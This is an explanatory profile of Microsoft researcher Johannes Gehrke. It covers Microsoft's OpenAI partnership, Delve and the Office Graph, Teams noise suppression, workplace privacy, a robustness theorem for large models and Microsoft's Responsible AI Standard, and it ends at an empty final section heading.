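# Johannes Gehrke and Microsoft Research's turn to large AI models

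## Gehrke's posts at Microsoft and the company's partnership with OpenAI

Johannes Gehrke is a computer scientist who works on databases, distributed systems and machine learning. He is a Technical Fellow, a senior technical rank at Microsoft, and from 2020 to 2023 he directed the company's research lab at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Over the same years he led machine learning for the backend of Microsoft Teams, the company's workplace chat and video-call program. He therefore worked on both research and products while Microsoft began to build its software around AI models from OpenAI.

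Those large models are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of data and can then use for many tasks. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-4, in March 2023. It takes a request in ordinary language and writes an answer, a summary or computer code. Copilot is Microsoft's name for its assistants built on large models, including those in Office and Teams.

### From Cornell to Copilot

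Gehrke earned his PhD at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1999, with a thesis on data mining, and taught computer science at Cornell University from that year until 2015. His best-known work there is on finding patterns quickly in large collections of records and on publishing statistics without exposing the people behind them, rather than on neural networks. The privacy research led to a new version of OnTheMap, a US Census Bureau tool that shows where people live and work. The new version used a variant of differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that they come out nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data. OnTheMap was the first official government data product with a provable guarantee of this kind. Gehrke also co-wrote a standard textbook, *Database Management Systems*.

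Gehrke worked in industry well before he left Cornell. His Microsoft biography lists him as chief scientist at FAST Search and Transfer, a Norwegian maker of search software, from 2005 to 2008. An older biography at UTRC, a transport research centre, gives the dates as 2007 to 2008 and calls FAST a Microsoft subsidiary, which it became in 2008. Sources also differ on when he joined Microsoft itself. His company biography puts him in product groups from 2013, while other accounts give 2012. Either way, his time there overlapped with his time at Cornell by a couple of years. *Johannes Gehrke*, the Blavatnik Awards' profile of him as a winner of its 2011 prize for young scientists, lists both a Cornell chair and the post of Distinguished Engineer at Microsoft as his current position.

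In the product groups, Gehrke built the Office Graph and Delve, and later the Teams messaging service and features such as noise suppression. By July 2019 he was head of architecture and machine learning for the Intelligent Communications and Conversations Cloud (IC3), the backend that powers Teams. Microsoft (2019) introduced him with this title on its research podcast and placed IC3 in the Experiences and Devices division, which makes products.

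Gehrke continued this work while he was lab director. A 2022 speaker biography, MIT Technology Review's *Johannes Gehrke*, lists him as lab director in Redmond and also as chief technology officer and head of machine learning for IC3. In October 2024, his Microsoft biography said he was working on "AI modeling and infrastructure for the Microsoft Copilots" and still heading machine learning for IC3. He therefore held the Teams job before, during and after his three years as director.

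His role at the end of 2026 is less clear. In the Fortune article *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*, Kahn (2026) describes how Nadella merged the consumer and business Copilot teams in March 2026 and names the executives who now lead them. Gehrke isn't among them, but he could still be working on Copilot, since Kahn mostly names executive vice presidents and a Technical Fellow could do a lot of the modelling work without being listed.

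### What a research lab does, and who was above Gehrke

Microsoft Research has labs in several countries and is separate from the company's product groups, which have to ship features and keep them working for paying customers. Its researchers publish papers and can spend years on questions that aren't yet relevant to any product, though they also give methods and code to the product groups.

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June 2026, lists 77,000 of the company's 223,000 employees under "product research and development". It gives no separate figure for Microsoft Research, and its discussion of research and development includes only one sentence on fundamental research, which the company promises to keep supporting. The labs presumably employ a small fraction of those 77,000 people.

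The director of an industrial lab typically decides whom to hire and which research areas should grow, and has some say in how much time researchers spend on product work. Gehrke's biographies list his title but don't describe his powers, so we can only guess how far this applies to him. But a lab director wouldn't normally decide whether the company buys a stake in another AI developer, or whose model goes into Office.

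People above him made those decisions. Peter Lee headed all of Microsoft Research during Gehrke's directorship. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, ranked above Lee, and Satya Nadella, chief executive since February 2014, ranked above Scott. Gehrke's Teams job was in a different part of the company, so he probably also answered to managers there.

### How Microsoft came to fund OpenAI

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit AI lab, and Microsoft was not among its backers. Much of what is public about how Microsoft became one comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case in early 2026. Musk's side chose the latest batch to support his claims, so the emails and testimony are a partial record.

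In 2016 OpenAI was running its research on Amazon's cloud, and Altman negotiated a small first deal with Microsoft for $50 million worth of computing over three years instead. A year later OpenAI asked Microsoft for much more computing, in the form of 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training neural networks. It wanted to train a system to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the cost and refused, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

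Microsoft's senior researchers weren't pushing for a bigger deal either. When executives discussed it in January 2018, Harry Shum, who then led the company's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI the year before and seen no sign that a breakthrough was close in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, had proposed a joint project on using AI to extend human intellect but sensed little interest at OpenAI. Scott wrote more bluntly that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

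By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind because of Google's lead over Microsoft in training models. He wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become very worried when he looked closely at the gap. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted to invest. Gates disagreed and, according to Nadella's testimony, wanted Microsoft to build its own AI and not bet so heavily on OpenAI. Nadella testified that he and Scott eventually drove the decision because they thought OpenAI's line of research was more promising than the alternatives. That research was the GPT series of large language models, which use the transformer, a neural network design.

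The companies announced the deal in July 2019. OpenAI had just set up a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit, which let it raise money from investors but put a ceiling on what they could earn. Microsoft committed $1 billion, and the deal included an option for another billion. In return it got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. Major decisions, such as a merger or a change in the company's structure, needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, with votes weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money, so no major decision could pass without its approval.

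There is no sign that Gehrke took part in any of this. GeekWire's account of the documents mentions neither him nor Lee, though that is weak evidence about who advised whom in private, given how Musk's side chose the documents. The dates are stronger evidence. Gehrke was in a product division when the companies signed and became lab director only the following year, so the partnership and the bet on large language models behind it were already in place when he took over the lab.

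Two later rounds did fall within his directorship. In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which it did not disclose until January 2023. That month it announced another $10 billion, after talks that began the previous summer, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The court documents again show Nadella and Scott in charge on Microsoft's side. In notes from 2022, Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott required OpenAI to reach $100 million in revenue to justify the next investment.

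The three rounds add up to the $13 billion that Kahn and others give as Microsoft's total commitment. Microsoft has paid this in stages and had paid $11.6 billion by 30 September 2025, according to a company filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. The figure in its annual report for the year to June 2026 was $11.9 billion, according to CentrumXP's Polish news report *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*.

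The partnership also barred Microsoft from training its own models above a certain size, Kahn reports. Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft hired in March 2024 to run a new AI division, told Kahn that this had confined the company to small language models. It isn't clear when the limit began, or whether it applied to Microsoft Research in Gehrke's time. If it did, it would help explain why the researchers who examined GPT-4 before its release were studying another company's model.

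### The terms as of late 2026

Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI became a problem in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and Microsoft learned of it only minutes before he did. Altman returned within days, but Kahn reports that the episode left Nadella shaken and looking for ways to reduce the risk. Hiring Suleyman was one of them. The two companies have since rewritten their agreement twice, and the current version is much looser than the original.

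| | July 2019 | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Commercial licence | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products run through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft is the exclusive provider | OpenAI can buy computing elsewhere, but developers' access to its models stays on Azure until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud; they normally come to Azure first |
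| What Microsoft earns from OpenAI, apart from cloud fees | A capped return on its investment | A share of revenue until a panel confirms AGI | A share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Microsoft's hold on OpenAI | Effective veto over major decisions | Stake of about 27% | Stake of about 27% |

Alongside the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent because Microsoft had held a veto since 2019. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's resulting stake at about $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing needs. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

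Under the earlier contract, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's access to later models. The 2025 agreement required an independent expert panel to verify any such claim and let Microsoft keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel found. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end sooner, in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first.

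In February 2026 a joint statement from Microsoft and OpenAI still described the licence as exclusive, but an amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April ended the exclusivity. The amendment also ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technological progress or a verdict about AGI. The rate stays at 20%, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). Microsoft kept its 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

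Microsoft has also used its freedom. In November 2025 it committed to investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and Copilot now runs partly on Anthropic's Claude models. When Gehrke moved to Copilot, it still ran only on OpenAI's GPT models.

Microsoft now receives more money from OpenAI than it puts in. CentrumXP reports that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 was $24.1 billion, including Azure services and the revenue share, about twice what Microsoft had paid in since 2019. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, puts the figure for the following quarter alone at $10 billion, or 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Hood had predicted something like this in July 2019, when she told Nadella and Scott that the real money would come from Azure and would far exceed any capped return on the investment. She was right about Azure, though the revenue is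 not all profit because Microsoft has to build the data centres that earn it. She could not have counted on the removal of the cap, which left Microsoft with a stake worth several times the revenue so far.

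## Trained models in Office and Teams before 2020

Gehrke gave his fullest public account of his product work in a podcast interview that Microsoft Research (2019) released on 17 July 2019. Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI that month, but he mentioned neither OpenAI nor language models. He talked about small models that each did one job, such as ranking a user's colleagues or cleaning up the sound on a call. His opinions are about those models, and he might say something different about his later work on Copilot.

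### How the Office Graph and Delve ranked people and documents

Around 2012 Gehrke and some colleagues from FAST thought of a better way to search inside a company. FAST had sold search software to firms such as Best Buy and the Financial Times. Consultants customised it for each customer, after which, he said, it looked like a black box. Microsoft was moving its customers' files and email into its own cloud, where software could record how people used them. Gehrke took a year's leave from Cornell to build the new system at Microsoft because it had the data.

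In Gehrke's view, search inside a company is harder than web search. Fewer people use it, so there are fewer searches to learn from. Office documents also have few links between them to show which ones matter, and they sit on many separate sites. The Office Graph makes up for this with what he called signals, the traces people leave as they work. For example, sharing a file is a signal that two people are collaborating.

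When Microsoft launched Delve, the first app built on the graph, the signals came from email, two file-storage services (OneDrive and SharePoint) and the workplace social network Yammer, according to eWeek's *Microsoft's Delve Office Graph-Powered App Goes Live*. By 2019 Gehrke also included Teams chats among the signals. The graph stores these signals as links from a person to other people and to documents. Microsoft's *Office Graph API and Cortana*, a guide for programmers from about 2015, lists the types of link. Some record plain facts, such as who a person's manager is or which files they opened or changed in the past three months. Software has to work out others, including "WorkingWith", which connects a person to the people they communicate or share with most.

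The software finds the people you work with by combining signals such as email, shared files and chats. Gehrke stressed that no single signal is enough. For example, someone who sends you an automatic report every morning would top a ranking based only on email, but would drop once the software also counted shared files and chats. He didn't say how much weight each signal gets.

The list of colleagues then helps to rank documents. Another link in the graph, "TrendingAround", identifies the files most popular among the people a user regularly communicates with. Delve showed these files in a personal feed, and users could also open a colleague's page to see what that colleague was working on. Delve only showed files the user already had permission to open.

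Clicks show whether a ranking is good. Gehrke's example was a user who gets a ranked list of colleagues and always clicks on the fifteenth person, never on the first fourteen, which is a sign that the fifteenth should be higher. Clicks are an imperfect guide because people also tend to click on whatever is at the top, but that tendency can't explain why someone would keep skipping the first fourteen names.

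White (2015) wrote in *Office Delve* that Nadella used Delve in a conference keynote in March 2015 as a prime example of how Microsoft was rethinking office work. Few people adopted it, though, and Microsoft retired it in December 2024. The graph, which began in 2014 as Delve's backend, has done much better, and Microsoft now describes it as part of every Microsoft 365 product. Gehrke said the team built Delve partly because the graph was too abstract to show people by itself.

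### Software 2.0

By 2019 Gehrke had moved on to Teams, where he wanted to replace hand-written code with trained models. He called this Software 2.0, the title of a 2017 essay by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at Tesla. Karpathy wrote that programmers write each instruction in ordinary software, but in Software 2.0 they choose a goal, collect examples of the right behaviour and sketch a neural network. Training then finds the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does.

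Gehrke said that companies used to hire experts in a field, such as audio, who turned what they knew into code, but now collect data that machine learning experts turn into a model. Teams had many components from different periods, and he planned to replace a whole chain of them with deep neural networks. He hoped to ship something by the end of 2019 and more throughout 2020.

He was frank that the tools for this were poor. Programmers have good ways to test ordinary code, find its bugs and rebuild it exactly as it was. They can split it into modules and write it in high-level languages that hide the details. For trained models he could offer only partial substitutes:

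- **Testing:** simulated environments, tests that another neural network generates, and inputs designed to fool the model.
- **Debugging:** very little. He wished anyone trying to debug a deep network good luck.
- **Abstractions:** nothing great yet, though he saw promise in software that designs models automatically and in "machine teaching", where a person who isn't a machine learning expert teaches the model.

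Karpathy had also asked who would build the missing tools, and warned that networks can fail silently, for instance by picking up biases from their training data. But he thought the shift was already happening across the industry. Gehrke said progress was "maybe at 1.5 or 1.6" on a scale from 1.0 to 2.0. This was an offhand guess, and it isn't clear whether he meant Microsoft or software developers in general.

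*Resonance* (Gupchup, Aazami and colleagues, 2020) describes replacing fixed numbers in the code of Skype, Microsoft's older calling app, with small models. Gehrke is the last of the paper's 26 authors. One of the numbers was how long Skype waits on a dead connection before it tries another network. Switching too early interrupts a call that would have recovered, but waiting too long makes the user hang up. People on phones hang up sooner than people at desktops, so no single number suits everyone.

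The team used a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The model picks one of five waiting times based on conditions such as the type of device and network, then gets a reward that depends on how long the call lasts. In the experiments it chose at random 20% of the time, so that it kept learning about options it would otherwise not have tried. It improved the call-length measure by 4.2% compared with the fixed waiting time. A similar model for screen sharing improved a measure of poor video by 9.9%, and one for audio improved a measure of poor sound by 1.1%. All three gains were statistically significant.

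Connecting the models to the rest of Skype was harder than training them. The audio code had access to the type of call but not the user's network, because programmers had deliberately isolated Skype's components. This is good practice in ordinary software, but it kept information from the models, and connecting each model took about two months. The team wrote a library, FeatureBroker, that cut this to two days. Gehrke's complaint about missing abstractions was therefore practical. The team thought their method could work for hundreds of settings in Skype but had tried it on three, so 1.5 seems too high, at least for Skype.

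### How Teams removes background noise

Noise suppression is a bigger example of the same approach, and there is good evidence connecting Gehrke to it. *A scalable noisy speech dataset and online subjective test framework* (Reddy, Beyrami and colleagues, 2019) lists him last of six authors, and the paper about the competition that followed in 2020 lists him last of thirteen. VentureBeat's *Microsoft Teams taps artificial intelligence for headache free meetings* shows that Robert Aichner, who led the AI team for Teams, worked in IC3, where Gehrke was head of machine learning. The papers don't specify each author's contribution, but heads of groups are often listed last, so Gehrke may have supervised the work more than he did it.

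Background noise was among the top five reasons why people rated Skype calls as poor. The traditional remedy is the Wiener filter, which cuts the sound into slices of about 20 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequencies. It measures the noise during pauses in speech and then multiplies each frequency *k* by

H(k) = Pₛ(k) / (Pₛ(k) + Pₙ(k))

where Pₛ is the estimated power of the speech and Pₙ that of the noise. If a frequency is nearly all speech, H is close to 1 and the sound stays. If it is nearly all noise, H is close to 0 and the sound goes. This works for a fan, which sounds the same during a pause as during a word. It fails for a barking dog, because the filter can't measure a bark that hasn't happened yet.

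A neural network can do the same multiplication but learn from examples how much of each frequency band to keep. Developers mix a clean recording of speech with a recording of noise and give the network the mixture. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output is as close as possible to the clean speech. Nobody has to label the data because the developers already have the clean recording. When trained on enough voices and noises, the network also works for people whose voices weren't in the training data.

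Noise suppression can't perfectly separate speech from noise where they overlap, and removing too much damages the voice. Reddy and colleagues limited how far one of their networks could turn the sound down, because this gave a better balance between leftover noise and distorted speech. Whether to remove some sounds is also a matter of taste. A Microsoft spokesperson told VentureBeat in spring 2020 that Teams would not filter out laughter, singing or musical instruments.

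The software has to do this during a live call. Aichner explained that it receives the sound in slices of 10 or 20 milliseconds and has to process each one in that time. That is too short to send the sound to a data centre and back, so the network runs on the user's own computer or phone. It therefore has to be small, a few megabytes, and must not drain the battery.

Developers also need people to judge whether the result sounds better. Listeners rate each clip from 1 to 5, and the average is the mean opinion score. The network SEGAN, for example, was good at removing noise but distorted the speech, and listeners gave it 2.17, less than the 2.45 they gave the untreated clips. Some programs estimate this score automatically, but when Reddy and colleagues had ten people rate each of 27,500 clips, the best program's scores had a correlation of only 0.78 with the human ones.

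In 2020 the team opened the problem to outsiders with a competition, which Reddy, Gopal and colleagues (2020) describe in *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge*. Entrants received about 500 hours of clean speech from public-domain audiobooks and some 70,000 clips of noise, and 19 teams sent in 28 submissions. Real-time entries had to process each slice of sound in less than half the slice's length on an ordinary Intel Core i5 processor. Other entries had no time limit, but neither kind could use sound from more than 40 milliseconds ahead. Listeners recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site rated the results after a check on their hearing and surroundings, and trick questions identified those who weren't paying attention.

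| Mean opinion score in the final round | Artificial mixtures without echo | Real recordings | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No processing | 3.13 | 2.83 | 2.85 |
| Best real-time entry | 4.00 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Best entry with no time limit | 4.07 | 3.40 | 3.52 |

The time limit lowered the best entry's score by only 0.1 points, which was encouraging for Teams. But the gains were much smaller on real recordings than on artificial mixtures, so training on artificial mixtures only partly prepares a network for real calls. In the first round, listeners rated four of the 28 submissions as worse than no processing, and Microsoft's example network made almost no difference. Gehrke was right to worry about testing, since a team that relied on automatic scores and artificial clips could easily have shipped something that made calls worse.

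If he meant noise suppression when he spoke of shipping something in 2019, it reached Teams users later than he had hoped. It was still unreleased in spring 2020. That December, Aichner wrote that human ratings had helped his team improve its models quickly and that most customers' Windows devices could run the result. Texas State University reproduced his post in *Reduce background noise in Microsoft Teams meetings with AI-based noise suppression*. By June 2022, Microsoft had turned the feature on by default for Windows, Mac and iOS (Microsoft, 2022).

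### Workers' data and their employers

The podcast's host asked Gehrke whether customers might be disturbed by how much information the software had. He answered that some had wanted Delve turned off because it felt too invasive, although it used only information they could already access, such as a document's version history. He concluded that what software "cooks" out of data can bother people more than the scattered pieces do. His privacy research at Cornell addressed a similar concern, that harmless-looking statistics could expose individuals.

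Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Demise of Office Delve* (2023) gives another reason for the uproar. Delve showed people documents they shouldn't have seen, because their companies had set SharePoint site permissions badly. Gehrke's objection, however, holds even when every permission is correct. The article also warned that Copilot could have the same permissions problem, with the added risk that it would use the documents to write new text.

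Microsoft's current rules address some of what he described. According to Microsoft's *Use the people API to get information about the people most relevant*, if two people email each other privately, their colleagues can't see that they work together unless the two also have a public connection, such as the same manager. *Item insights overview* explains that a document you open can become a recommendation for others only if you also edit it, comment on it or share it.

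Gehrke was most confident about the limits on what Microsoft's own staff could see. He said that he had never seen any customer data, and that his engineers couldn't read the data they trained models on or look at the models themselves. They saw only how well the models performed. The noise suppression work supports his account, because the limits made that work harder. Aichner told VentureBeat that he would have loved to train on real Teams calls, but his team wasn't allowed to look at customer data and had to use audiobooks and sounds from YouTube.

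These limits protect customers from Microsoft, but they don't protect workers from their employers. Gehrke conceded in the Microsoft Research interview that the employer usually owns all the data at work, at least in the United States. He still thought Microsoft should use it to make people more productive, not to tell a manager that someone left at four o'clock. He argued that workers and employers want the same thing, since a more productive worker helps the company. That is often true, but Microsoft's customer is the employer, and the employer's interests conflict with the worker's when a manager wants to know who left at four.

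He made a similar argument about time. He said customers "hire" Microsoft to get a job done, so his teams, unlike some consumer companies, didn't try to increase the time people spent in an app. This is plausible because Microsoft sells subscriptions, but the employer pays for them and may have its own reasons to count what people do in the app.

Microsoft soon built such counting into a product, Productivity Score, which gave each organisation up to 800 points, partly for how much its staff used tools like chat and shared files. A preview version also showed managers and administrators what named workers had done over 28 days. Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher in Vienna, pointed out that an employer could see on how many days a person had sent email or used chat, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*. After a week of public criticism,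 Microsoft removed the names on 1 December and kept the score for whole organisations (Microsoft, 2020). That change brought the company close to Gehrke's position on managers. There is no sign that he had any part in the product, which came from the Microsoft 365 business in the year he took over the Redmond lab.

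## What Gehrke said as director of the Redmond lab, 2020–2023

Gehrke gave two talks and hosted a third session at public events in 2022, all before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. There seem to be no transcripts, only a list of chapters, a short description and an abstract, which show his subjects but not his arguments.

### Three appearances in 2022

The talk with the fullest outline is the one Gehrke gave at Future Compute, an MIT Technology Review conference for business and IT leaders. Microsoft Research's video page, *MIT Technology Review’s Future Compute Conference 2022* (2022), divides excerpts from the talk into eight chapters.

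| Start | Subject | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 1:42 | Large models and software development | 2 minutes |
| 3:44 | AI and creative work | 7 minutes |
| 10:39 | Decision support for farming | 3 minutes |
| 13:46 | Precision medicine | 5 minutes |
| 18:54 | Climate change and Microsoft's sustainability goals | 1 minute |
| 19:50 | Microsoft's approach to responsible AI | 4 minutes |
| 23:55 | Exponential trends in machine learning | 1 minute |
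| 24:58 | Machine learning and molecular simulation | Runs to the end |

In 2019, Gehrke's public examples were small models that each did one job in Office or Teams. In 2022, he was talking about large models and science. Farming, medicine and climate took up about nine minutes of the video, much more than software development did.

He hosted one of three plenaries at Microsoft's research conference, which ran from 18 to 20 October 2022 according to Microsoft Research's *Research Summit 2022* (2022). His was on the future of cloud computing, including the physical equipment in data centres and how to operate it, and the other two were on scientific discovery and health. Microsoft Research's *Emerging foundations for planet-scale computing* (2022) lists three other participants, so much of the content was probably theirs. The subject suited his background in distributed systems, and large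 models depend on such data centres.

The programme in Samsung Research's *Samsung AI Forum 2022* (2022) lists a 25-minute slot for Gehrke at a Samsung conference in Seoul on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT was released. In his abstract, *Efficient, large scale AI*, he wrote that Microsoft wanted better models for its products and services, and models that are "responsible and fair and mindful of emerging opportunities and risks". He had discussed privacy at length in 2019, and here he added fairness and risk, though only in half a sentence.

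Gehrke's abstract is weak evidence of his personal views because it closely resembles other Microsoft texts from that autumn. In it, he promised to discuss the "key drivers" of large-scale AI and how to bring its benefits to "more people more often". The abstract for a keynote at the October summit, Microsoft Research's *Toward AI that empowers more people more of the time* (2022), has the same key drivers and almost the same slogan.

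There is better evidence that efficiency was a priority for his lab. Five of the seven organisers of a workshop on the subject that October worked in Redmond, according to Microsoft Research's *Efficient Large-Scale AI Workshop* (2022). The organisers wanted models that took less computing and human effort to train and run. One talk was on "mixture of experts" models, which use only a few of their many parts for each input, so a model can grow without needing proportionally more computing to run. Another was on finding language model designs efficient enough for a user's own device. The workshop also had a session on using human feedback to make models do what people intend.

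### Why a smooth fit needs a large model

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), by Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research and the mathematician Mark Sellke, proved a theorem that gave one reason to think large AI models are worth having. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. GeekWire, in a 2024 history of AI at Microsoft, reports that the paper helped convince Nadella and other leaders to spend billions more on AI infrastructure.

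Bubeck and Sellke wanted to explain why neural networks work well with far more parameters than they seem to need. In classical theory, a model needs about *n* parameters to match *n* examples exactly, just as *n* equations can determine *n* unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a model needs many more to match them smoothly, meaning that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. Smoothness matters because someone can fool a model that lacks it, for instance by altering a photo too slightly for a person to notice.

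The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant *L*, the steepest rate at which the output changes as the input changes. A lower *L* means a smoother model. Suppose there are *n* examples, each made of *d* numbers, and the correct answers contain some random error. If a model with *p* parameters fits the answers more closely than that error should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

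L ≥ √(nd / p)

*L* can therefore stay near 1 only if *p* is at least about *n × d*. For example, about 10,000 parameters are enough to match 10,000 pictures of 1,000 pixels each, but a smooth match needs about 10 million.

| Parameters (*p*) | Lower limit on *L*, leaving out constants |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 3.2 |
| 10 million | 1 |

The proof compares how unlikely a smooth function is to match random errors with how many functions the model can try:

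1. Pick one smooth function before seeing the data. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the chance of the function's output differing from its average by *t* or more is at most 2 exp(−dt² / 2cL²), where *c* is a constant. When *d* is large, the output is almost the same for nearly every input.
2. Such a function can't follow errors that go up and down at random. The chance that it matches them on all *n* examples is roughly exp(−nd / L²).
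3. A model with *p* parameters can produce roughly exp(*p*) different functions. One of them is likely to match the errors only if *p* is at least about nd / L², which rearranges to the formula above.

Isoperimetry holds for bell-curve data, for example, but may not hold for real photos and text. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions of the law without this assumption. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to models with several outputs and to data in which each item depends on the one before.

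A company can't use the theorem to decide how big its language model should be. The theorem sets only a minimum, so a model with *n × d* parameters could still be far from smooth. The full formula also includes a factor of 1/512, so the numbers in the table show how the limit changes with size, not how steep a real model would be. The theorem also applies only to models that fit the random errors in their data. Large language models are typically trained on most of their text only once or a few times and don't fit it that closely.

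I would therefore be surprised if the theorem did more than support a decision that Microsoft's leaders were already inclined to make.

The dates also support this. Scott warned Nadella in 2019 about Google's lead, and Microsoft made two commitments to OpenAI by March 2021, months before the NeurIPS conference that December. Peter Lee told GeekWire that the paper was a "major, major moment", but as head of Microsoft Research he had an interest in crediting research. GeekWire doesn't quote Nadella on the paper or specify how much of the spending the paper influenced.

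Nothing public connects Gehrke with the result. He isn't an author, GeekWire's history doesn't mention him, and Bubeck explained the work in Microsoft Research's video *A law of robustness and the importance of overparametrization in deep learning* (2021). As a lab director he may have encouraged this kind of theory, but that is a guess.

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, argue that pursuing ever-larger AI models is a mistake because it draws attention away from uses in health, education and the climate, and concentrates power in a few hands. Gehrke covered both medicine and climate in his Future Compute talk, so the first objection fits it poorly. The second is harder to answer with efficiency research. Cheaper models let more people use AI, but if the same few companies build them, those companies still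 decide how AI develops.

### Microsoft's responsible AI rules

When Microsoft's managers spoke of responsible AI in 2022, the company already had specific internal rules for it, called the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft introduced the first version internally in 2019 and published the second on 21 June 2022, five days after it posted the video of Gehrke's talk. The rules are for product development, so they probably affected his Teams job more directly than his work as lab director.

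The second version, Microsoft (2022), has 17 goals under six principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. A team building an AI system had to:

1. Assess early on how the system could affect people, organisations and society, and get reviewers' approval before starting development.
2. Check whether the system had a "sensitive use", and if so report it to the Office of Responsible AI, a central group.
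3. Set targets for performance and acceptable errors, then test the system against them before release. For fairness, this included the largest acceptable gap between demographic groups.
4. Tell customers about the system's limits, and plan how to switch it off or return to an earlier version if it failed.

Speech recognition shows why Microsoft wanted such rules. A study in March 2020 found that the industry's speech-to-text systems made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. In its announcement of the Standard, Microsoft (2022) admitted that its testing before release hadn't covered enough variety in how people speak. It brought in a sociolinguist, set out to collect more data, and wrote the procedure into the Standard.

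Under the rules, Microsoft also withdrew a tool meant to infer emotions from faces, partly because scientists don't agree on what emotions are, and restricted who could use its face recognition and synthetic voices. But teams set many of their own targets. If a system missed its targets for human oversight, for instance, the team had to agree with reviewers on a plan for managing the gap, but the Standard didn't explicitly forbid releasing the system in the meantime.

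The Standard did not fit large models well. It required teams to list a system's intended uses and show that it worked for each, which is hard for a model that people can use for almost anything. Teams also had to test for demeaning or stereotyped outputs, but the Standard set no numerical targets for them and acknowledged that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

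In the 2024 keynote *Research in the Era of AI*, Lee said that Microsoft had gone from having a single responsible AI organisation to building this work into "literally every engineering group", as well as finance, security and legal departments, and that hundreds of people now worked on it. Lee added that some of Microsoft Research's best experts had helped to build safeguards for the first products with GPT-4.

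His account makes the change sound more clear-cut than it was. The 2022 rules already gave product teams most of the work, and the central office still exists. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, "champions" in the product groups help colleagues follow the rules, while the Office of Responsible AI oversees sensitive uses. Smith, Microsoft's president, and Scott lead a council above them.

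Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. The 2026 version has separate requirements for models, for the platforms developers build on, and for finished applications. Core requirements always apply, while others apply only in certain situations, such as when an AI agent can act for a user. This suits large models better because Microsoft can examine a model separately from each product that uses it. The new version also has a first chapter on how Microsoft uses other companies' AI applications, and a policy on emotional conversations that requires stronger protection for young people.

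The number of reviews has grown too. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019. Over 450 of them came in the year to June 2026, and more than 30% of those involved agents or similar autonomous features. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features that year. These figures show that teams use the process, but they don't measure how often it stops something harmful.

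Critics have two main complaints. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, objects in its piece *Responsible AI Standard* that Microsoft's commitments are voluntary and give users no rights they can enforce. That is true of the Standard, though laws such as the EU's AI Act now impose some duties on Microsoft. Mary Jo Foley, an analyst who has covered the company for decades, told GeekWire that Microsoft had at times glossed over security and compliance in its focus on AI. In 2024, two years after the Standard made privacy and security requirements, problems with both delayed Recall, a major AI feature for Microsoft's new PCs.

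Outsiders now do some of the testing. In the year the 2026 report covers, Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks and attacks, and eight firms and government institutes that know about dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. These testers can find problems that Microsoft's own staff miss, but Microsoft still decides what to release.

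## GPT-4 inside Microsoft Research and Gehrke's move to Copilot

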